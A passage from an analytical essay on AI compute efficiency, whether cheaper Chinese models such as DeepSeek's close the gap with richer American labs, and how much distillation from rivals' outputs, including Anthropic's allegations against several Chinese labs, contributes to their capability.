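The yearly rate is even less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that Amodei's fourfold rate may count some hardware gains twice. It puts improvements in the learning algorithm alone at about 30% a year, excluding better data. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a median of 16-fold a year for the rate at which later models reach a level that others have already reached.

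The table shows the factor that each rate leaves unexplained in three comparisons. A value of 1 is on trend, and a higher value means the model took less money or compute than the trend predicts. The Sonnet column assumes a cost of $30 million, a gap of ten months and Amodei's factor of 2 for quality. The other two columns compare training compute and assume the models are equally good, with gaps of five months for Llama and four for o1.

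| Yearly improvement | V3 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 against Llama 3.1 405B | R1 against o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.2 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| 3× | 1.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 4× | 0.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 10× | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 16× | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Compared with Sonnet, V3 is about on trend at Amodei's rate and well below it at Epoch AI's, but it is far ahead of the trend at every rate when compared with Llama. The choice of comparison model therefore matters more than the rate, at least within the range most researchers consider plausible. Sonnet is the better comparison for judging who sets the frontier, because Meta was not the most efficient of the well-funded labs. However, Sonnet has the least public data, and the only figure for its cost comes from the person making the argument.

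Even if Amodei's numbers are right, a trend in efficiency is only the sum of what researchers have found, and DeepSeek found or adopted enough savings to keep roughly to the trend with fewer chips than the leaders. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that DeepSeek was the first company to demonstrate the expected cost reduction, that no Chinese company had been first before, and that the reason was talented engineers rather than the export controls. DeepSeek is therefore a serious research lab, but research does not replace spending, because a rival on the same trend with ten times the compute can still build a better model.

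### The asymmetry test

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* generalizes that last point, arguing that an efficiency gain helps a poorer lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than its richer rivals.

Suppose a rich lab has ten times the compute of a poor one and the two are equally efficient. If a technique triples both labs' efficiency, the rich lab still has ten times the effective compute. If it triples the poor lab's efficiency but raises the rich lab's by only 50%, the ratio falls to 10 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 5. To close the gap completely, the poor lab needs a tenfold efficiency gain that the rich lab cannot use.

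Before DeepSeek became famous, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) described two effects of a shared efficiency gain. The "access effect" is that more people can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the largest spenders, can get more from the same budget. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the labs that spend most and spread to others as costs fall.

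### Ceilings

Pilz and colleagues allow for one exception, in tasks such as reading handwritten digits. Programs have done this with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a useful lead. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in general.

Suppose a model must get all T tokens of a task right. Its prediction error L falls as a power of training compute C, L = A × C^(−α), where A and α are constants. If we ignore the error that no model can remove, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L). The chance of failing the task is then about 1 − e^(−LT), which is close to LT when LT is small, so the failure rate falls as the same power of compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the failure rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, which implies that α is about 0.15 and that a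 tenfold compute advantage cuts it by about 30%.

So if the poor lab's model fails 10% of tasks, the rich lab's fails about 7%, and their scores differ by 3 points. Once shared progress has brought the poor lab's failure rate down to 1%, the rich lab's is 0.7%. Their scores are now almost identical, but the rich lab's model still makes 30% fewer mistakes.

The paper proves that for any score with an upper limit, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, even if the rich lab's compute keeps growing exponentially faster. For measures without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on the shape of the curve). The paper illustrates this with two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct. Correctness can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually see little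 difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, and will keep seeing a difference.

On MMLU, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 87% and 89%. Scores that close to the ceiling are weak evidence that a cheap model has caught up. Even if spending does buy a lead at the frontier, that lead may not be worth paying for in many everyday uses.

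### Original research

Invention may pass the asymmetry test, as Epoch AI accepts that scarcity might help. A lab with small training runs loses less when one fails, so it can risk an untested design, while a lab preparing a run many times larger has more reason to keep to methods it trusts. DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO show that labs with less compute can do high-quality original work.

Epoch AI still thinks that richer labs probably innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and some techniques save more compute at larger scales. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to such techniques. Richer labs also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for purchasing power,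 the difference is about two to one. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed large Transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 80,000 times less than V3's pre-training, and the researchers ran them on a single machine with eight chips. Many poorer organisations could have afforded that. Google may have developed the Transformer first because it employed more good researchers, an advantage of money but not specifically of compute. The record does show that rich labs have not become complacent, contrary to what the scarcity argument might suggest.

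Scarcity may also change which ideas a lab looks for. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for signs of this. They used keywords to find papers on saving compute or memory, and tracked the difference between Chinese and American output from the quarter before the October 2022 export controls. China's relative output rose in several areas, including compressing models, running them efficiently and fine-tuning only a few of their parameters.

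This fits the scarcity argument, but the comparison uses numbers of papers rather than shares. China's total AI output was growing quickly relative to America's, so some of the increase would probably have appeared in any topic. The areas that Jin and colleagues highlight mostly make models cheaper to adapt and run, whereas a lab needs cheaper training to close a gap in training compute. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused the increase.

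### Copying

A lab can copy its rivals' methods if it cannot invent better ones. Academics did this with RoseTTAFold, a system that came close to AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI understands that they knew AlphaFold 2 went directly from alignments of related protein sequences to a structure, used attention, and had a module that treated a rotated structure as the same structure. They did not know the detailed architecture, the training objectives or the training methods. Google DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

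Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, based on four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips at 30% utilisation, and that AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹. The RoseTTAFold estimate implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations per second per chip, which is the V100's 16-bit rating without its tensor cores, the circuits designed for this kind of arithmetic. Using them raises the rating about fourfold. If the team used the tensor cores at the same utilisation, RoseTTAFold took more compute than AlphaFold 2 and still scored ten points lower. The case is therefore poor evidence that copying saves training compute, though it is good evidence that an outline is enough to get most of the way to a breakthrough.

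Labs replicated o1 faster, with DeepSeek releasing R1 four months after OpenAI's September 2024 preview. *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies* takes this as proof that no lab's "secret sauce" stays secret for long, and that fast followers can match the leaders more cheaply. Amodei attributes the speed to how new reinforcement learning for reasoning was. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could compete. He expected this to end quickly as labs raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

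The explanation is plausible, but it is a problem for the spending view. If every lab was still spending little on this kind of training, OpenAI reached the frontier in reasoning by having a new idea first, not by outspending the others on that training. Epoch AI names reasoning models as a possible exception to its rule that original ideas rarely make up for a tenfold gap in compute, but adds that OpenAI also had plenty of chips.

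It is also unclear how much compute R1 saved. Epoch AI's guess at o1's training compute assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. The guess is so uncertain that o1 may have taken less compute than R1, so the estimated tenfold gap between the two models is not good evidence for either side.

Rich labs also copy other labs. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, one of the fastest copiers was a lab with plenty of compute. Researchers also move between companies in both directions.

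Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that delay leaves the lab behind by a factor of only 4^(3/12), or about 1.4. A tenfold gap in compute is a larger problem, because even a lab that copied perfectly would only match the leader's efficiency and would still have a tenth of its compute. Copying therefore keeps the gap between the two labs from growing but cannot close it.

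Copying could also favour the poorer lab by sparing it the failed experiments behind each idea, which would leave more compute for its final training run. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax devotes a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI does, which fits this theory, but that Z.ai does not. Training on the outputs of stronger models is the only route that Epoch AI expects to clearly favour poorer labs. It guesses that this could make a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it.

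### Why savings can raise spending

When Nvidia's shares fell after R1's release, many investors seem to have reasoned that efficient labs would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that Nadella's conclusion was probably right but the analogy was poor. Better fuel economy, for example, mostly saves drivers money, and most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total consumption.

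What matters, on Epoch AI's analysis, is how readily people replace other goods and services with AI when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, while AI is a small part of the economy, its share of total spending changes roughly in proportion to

p^(1 − σ)

where p is the price of AI. If σ is 1.5, halving the price raises AI's share of spending by about 41%. If σ is 0.5, the same price cut lowers the share by about 29%.

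The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As it fell, US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of the economy, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects spending on AI to keep rising as costs fall for longer than spending on computers did, because AI could replace human labour in many jobs. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, roughly a hundred times what the country spends on computing hardware. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, Epoch AI would expect further cost reductions to lower total spending.

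A second reason, specific to training, is that a better method makes a larger run more attractive by raising the performance a lab can expect from it. Epoch AI thinks this is true of V3's latent attention and its way of balancing experts, which should work at scales far beyond DeepSeek's. Amodei likewise expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's findings that were new to them and keep spending billions, getting better models than they had planned.

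Spending has risen as predicted. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, since investors who expect large profits from AI would pay for both research and chips. Much of the money may also go on serving customers rather than training.

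Those customers help pay for the next round of chips, and most Chinese labs have fewer such customers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms had about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

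## The case that cheap models draw on expensive ones

A lab that trains its model on a stronger model's answers gets part of the benefit of the stronger model's compute without paying for that compute. On this view, the low-cost models are partly a by-product of the expensive ones, and much of what produced their capability is not counted in their own training compute. The method also favours poorer labs, since a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

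There is now considerable evidence that Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models, though nearly all of it comes from the companies that object to the practice. It is harder to establish how much compute this saved. No near-frontier lab seems to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without a rival's outputs.

### How one model learns from another

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A strong model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06 and "Melbourne" 0.02. Ordinary training text contains only the word that the writer chose, and training on it minimises

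loss = −log q(written token)

where q is the probability that the model in training gives to that token. In strict distillation, the student has the teacher's whole list of probabilities, p, and minimises

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

summed over the vocabulary. This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From one position in the text, the student learns that Canberra is right, that Sydney is the likeliest mistake, and roughly how unlikely everything else is.

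Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text without the full list of probabilities, so a rival can only use the first formula, with the teacher as the writer. This still works because a teacher that answers the same question 100 times will write "Canberra" about 90 times, but the student needs many more examples than it would with the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that "synthetic data" is a better name for this than distillation.

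The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, and the student model learns little from it about how to solve the problem. A trace can supply thousands of tokens of working, including dead ends and corrections. American labs mostly hide or summarise their models' traces, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

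A lab can also use a stronger model to grade answers, write practice tasks or clean up data. These uses fall outside both definitions of distillation because the student doesn't imitate the stronger model's text, but the lab still draws on a model that someone else paid for.

### Distillation inside a single lab

DeepSeek also distils its own models. It used a model from the R1 series to write reasoning examples for V3's post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of this on the older V2.5. The examples raised V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 74.6% to 83.2%, and roughly doubled the length of its answers.

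For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one by distillation. Because DeepSeek owned all the specialist models, it could use their output probabilities as well as their text.

American labs do the same. OpenAI distils its larger models into "mini" versions. An earlier Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of its success to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. In all these cases the lab paid for the teacher model, so none of them shows a poor lab borrowing from a rich one. If anything, the practice favours rich labs, which can afford larger private teachers.

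### What OpenAI alleges about DeepSeek

OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, according to a timeline on DEV Community, a site for programmers. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had used automated means to extract outputs, in breach of OpenAI's terms of service. Lambert says the accusation over R1 was that DeepSeek stole hidden reasoning traces.

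DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company accepts that V3 may have learned indirectly from the OpenAI answers in its web data, but denies adding such text on purpose.

Even if OpenAI is right, a campaign to collect reasoning traces could not explain most of V3's saving in compute. Labs use reasoning traces mainly in post-training. Before any post-training, V3's base model matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B's on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute. The stray answers on web pages could have helped V3's base model, but Meta collected its text from the same web, though somewhat earlier.

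### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic published its first detailed allegations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that the company told US senators in June of nearly 29 million more by Alibaba's Qwen lab. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), names seven labs and gives counts for five, totalling about 190 million exchanges.

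| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |
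| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of the exchanges in the February total, and DeepSeek, the best-known name, for less than 1%. By July, DeepSeek was averaging about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times its entire February count. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total.

The counts overstate the amount of training data, because the labs also used Claude for other things. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and also had Claude judge its models' answers. Alibaba used Claude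 to help build software for training its models.

Outsiders can't check any of this, because only Anthropic has the logs. It says it matched the traffic to particular labs with high confidence, partly because some account data pointed to named researchers. Anthropic also has a stake in the question. In February it argued that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, so their success was no evidence that the controls had failed. Anthropic may well be able to tell from the logs who sent the requests, but not how much better the resulting models were.

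DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February allegations, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### The dispute over Kimi K3

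Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* reports that within about a week, a senior White House official accused the company of secretly copying Anthropic's models to build K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the charge had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of the statement by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows that the ministry also argued that distillation is common in both countries. After Anthropic's September report, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reported the ministry's position that such charges have no basis in fact or law.

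The ministry's counter-charge is true of at least one company. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, its first model. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, so Thinking Machines did not evade a ban on access.

K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert says one would expect this from a model trained on text that Claude wrote, since it learns to predict the phrases in that text. But a model can also pick up such phrases from web pages, as V3 may have done with OpenAI's. K2.5's use of the name suggests that its training data included Claude's text, but doesn't show how much or whether Moonshot included it deliberately.

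The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Claude for K3. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, on 9 June, five weeks before K3. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus, an older and weaker line of models. Its count of 23 million exchanges runs to the end of July, so some of them came too late to affect K3.

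### Is that a lot of data?

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times that would have been reasonable. He judges that both companies had enough data to improve their models' post-training meaningfully.

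Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On the same assumption, they come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI finds that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, which makes DeepSeek's total look less trivial. Both views can be right, because the value of the data depends on the student model. A model that has never done long reasoning can learn it from a small set of examples, but by 2026 DeepSeek's models already reasoned well and had less to gain from another few billion tokens.

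If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were equally long, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10–26% of the text used to pre-train V3. This probably overestimates how much text Alibaba could learn from, because in long software tasks much of each exchange is code and documents that the user supplies, rather than text that Claude writes.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek ran the best-known public test of distillation on its own model, R1. It had R1 write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 of other kinds, and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. The smaller models in the table come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Their compute is calculated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the 18 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pre-trained the family.

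| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student is not a cheap model, because its pre-training took about as much compute as R1's. It has fewer active parameters than R1, but Alibaba trained it on more text. It still scored lower than R1 on all three tests. Distillation removed the need for reinforcement learning, but for R1 that step took much less compute than pre-training.

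The smaller students do save compute. DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 39.2% on AIME and 59.1% on GPQA. The 14-billion-parameter student equals it on GPQA with slightly less than half the compute, and the 7-billion student is well ahead of it in competition mathematics with about a quarter. The saving is therefore about twofold for science questions and more than fourfold for mathematics. Even this comparison favours the two smallest students in mathematics, because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in the subject.

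Epoch AI made a similar comparison and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch is suspicious of a method whose benefit varies so much between tests, and warns against generalizing from either figure.

Part of the gain comes from learning to reason at length, which a model can also do without a teacher. DeepSeek tested this by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a model of this size, distillation was both cheaper and much more effective than reinforcement learning alone. The result may not carry over to a model as large as V3, which reached 77.9% without a teacher in the R1-Zero experiment.

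### Fine-tuning for a few hundred dollars

Two academic projects from early 2025 took the same approach on tiny budgets. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, made Sky-T1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 examples from another reasoning model, QwQ. This took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. For s1, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained for 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. The model behind s1 scored 26.7% before the project and 56.7% after it, helped by a technique that extends its reasoning.

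Assuming typical hardware utilisation, s1's training run took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba had used about 350,000 times as much compute to pre-train the model s1 started from, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for V3. The thousand examples in s1's training set can't contain much mathematics, so they seem to have taught the model to use knowledge it already had from pre-training.

These projects are evidence that reasoning is cheap to add to a strong base model once someone else has built a teacher model. They were the first to show how few examples this takes. But a lab that wants to compete near the frontier also has to train a strong base model, which no one has done for $450.

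### The figure of 60,000

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), at the computer maker Lenovo, report a much larger saving in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-8B, a newer Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on outputs from an updated R1. The resulting model scored 86% on AIME 2024, about the same as Alibaba's far larger Qwen3-235B at 85.7%. Wani and colleagues write that Qwen3-235B required nearly 60,000 times more training compute.

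They count two costs for the distilled model. The teacher has to write the examples, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and the student has to learn from them, which takes 6:

2 × (685 × 10⁹) × (0.6 × 10⁹) + 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (0.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Two of these inputs are doubtful. The teacher uses only 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters on each token, so counting all of them makes the figure too high. The 0.6 billion tokens work out to only 750 per example, which is short for reasoning traces and makes the figure too low. With 37 billion parameters and Epoch AI's 4 billion tokens, the total is 4.9 × 10²⁰, so the two errors mostly cancel out.

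The main problem is that the sum leaves out the training of both the base model that DeepSeek fine-tuned and the teacher. Wani and colleagues put the base model's pre-training at 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher's training at 5.2 × 10²⁴. For the larger Qwen, however, they count all of pre-training. They also count all 235 billion parameters, although the model uses only 22 billion on each token. Counting only those 22 billion lowers its compute from 5.08 × 10²⁵ to 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how many times more compute the larger model took, depending on what is counted.

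| Costs counted for the distilled model | Compute (FLOP) | Ratio as published | Ratio with active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 60,000 | 5,600 |
| Distillation and base model | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2.7 |
| Distillation, base model and teacher | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 | 0.7 |

With everything included, the distilled model took more compute than the one it matched. But counting all of the teacher's compute toward one student overstates what that student required, since a teacher can train many students and also serve customers. Which row to use depends on the question. The first row covers the compute used by someone who downloads the base model and the examples. The middle row is the closest fit for a lab like DeepSeek or Moonshot, which trains its own base model and, in the alleged cases, draws on a rival's teacher.

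Even 2.7 overstates the benefit of distillation, because DeepSeek's model matches the larger Qwen only in competition mathematics. On GPQA, a science test, DeepSeek's model scored 61.1% and the larger Qwen 71.1%. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-8B, which starts from the same base model as DeepSeek's, scored 76% on AIME and 62% on GPQA. DeepSeek's version was ten points better in competition mathematics and no better in science.

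### What reasoning traces add

Rivals go to some trouble to get traces, so it matters how much these add to plain answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, used one teacher, Qwen3-235B, to answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on each set and tested them on 18 benchmarks. These are the average scores on mathematics problems with open-ended answers:

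| Student size (parameters) | Trained on plain answers | Trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 |

The teacher scored 92.1. Students trained on traces beat students of the same size trained on plain answers in 28 of 40 comparisons, and a 3-billion-parameter student with traces beat a 14-billion-parameter student without them. But traces are 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers and take correspondingly more compute to train on. When Boizard and colleagues held training compute equal instead of size, the students trained on plain answers mostly did better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student with plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student with traces using a fifth of the compute.

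These comparisons must cover only the cost of fine-tuning, because a 7-billion-parameter model could not be five times cheaper than a 3-billion one if pre-training were included. A near-frontier lab has already paid for its base model and can't swap it for a larger one at fine-tuning prices, so the comparison at equal size is more relevant to it, and traces do clearly better in that comparison. The disadvantage of traces at equal compute also shrank as the student models got larger, and the models in dispute are far larger than 14 billion parameters.

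A lab may not need many traces. Students got most of the benefit when the first three-quarters of their training data was plain answers and only the last quarter was traces. But when all the training questions were mathematical, switching from plain answers to traces lowered average scores on general open-ended tasks, from 31.8 to 8.2 for the smallest student and from 70.8 to 69.2 for the largest.

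Boizard and colleagues gave every student a teacher, so their experiment doesn't measure what distillation saves compared with having none.

### Savings across a wider range of skills

Epoch AI looked for evidence from models that do well on many tests and found two rough examples. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The token count also leaves out the computing used to generate synthetic data, which Lambert says took millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits. For comparison, V3's whole training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, on faster chips.

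The other example is OpenAI's mini models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Yet in blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a poorer lab needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, but not by a factor of ten. Olmo 3's savings were in tokens and the mini models' were in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. The mini models also learned from teacher models inside the same company, and those teachers may have provided more than text. Still, a several-fold saving is consistent with the two- to fourfold savings of R1's students over V3, and with the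 factor of 2.7 that remains of the figure of 60,000.

A threefold saving would narrow a tenfold gap in effective compute to 3.3-fold. Compared with o1, R1 appeared to beat a threefold yearly trend by a factor of about 7. The same saving would account for more than half of that factor on a logarithmic scale, if the estimate of o1's compute were reliable enough.

Distillation has limits. Very small students lose too much of their teacher's ability, as the R1 results show, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also be tuned to familiar benchmarks, and would then score worse on tests their developers haven't seen.

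### Why labs still need reinforcement learning

The most serious objection to this argument is that labs now train their best models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which, as Lambert points out, a model has to learn from its own attempts. If a stronger model wrote the answers that GRPO compares, the comparison would show little about which of the student's own methods work. Generating the answers takes most of the compute in this kind of training, so a lab can't save that compute by collecting text from Claude.

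*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes a rival's outputs as mostly "cold-start" data, used before reinforcement learning so that the model can solve at least some of the problems and learn from those successes. A lab without these outputs could have its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct attempts and repeat. That would take more compute, but it works, and R1-Zero succeeded with reinforcement learning alone. The researcher therefore expects that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much.

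R1-Zero is good but imperfect evidence for this, because V3's base model had already been trained on web text that included answers from OpenAI's models. The researcher also has a stake in the question, because Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs.

The same essay argues that Western labs also distil, but from people. They pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but using a model is far cheaper and quicker. If so, some of the savings from distillation are in wages and time, which a comparison of training compute doesn't capture.

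Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance. He considers it most useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs its first set of worked solutions. The best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one, and developers of open models have had trouble using the newest models as teachers.

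Anthropic disagrees about the size of the effect. It says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and using software tools from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It has published no figures, so nobody can compare the gains with what reinforcement learning would have achieved.

Anthropic's September allegations complicate the sceptics' case. The Zyphra researcher says the real bottleneck in reinforcement learning is building good practice environments and reliable graders, which labs must do for themselves. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build such environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and solutions. A strong model can therefore help with the part of the work that distillation can't replace. But American labs use their own, probably better, models in the same way, so this help is less one-sided than distillation.

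### Do the heaviest users have the best models?

If a rival's outputs were the main source of capability, the labs that collected the most should tend to have the best models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), Lambert ranked labs by their strongest model as of July 2026. Moonshot came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, while Zhipu came fifth and Alibaba eighth. Yet Alibaba's alleged use of Claude was more than six times Moonshot's and over forty times Zhipu's. Anthropic says this use contributed to several generations of Qwen, including the 3.7 series that Lambert ranked.

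This is weak evidence, because it covers only three labs, the counts cover different periods, and a lab may distil more heavily because it is behind. Alibaba's later models may also have gained more from the data. But it suggests that the quantity of rival output matters less than how a lab uses it.

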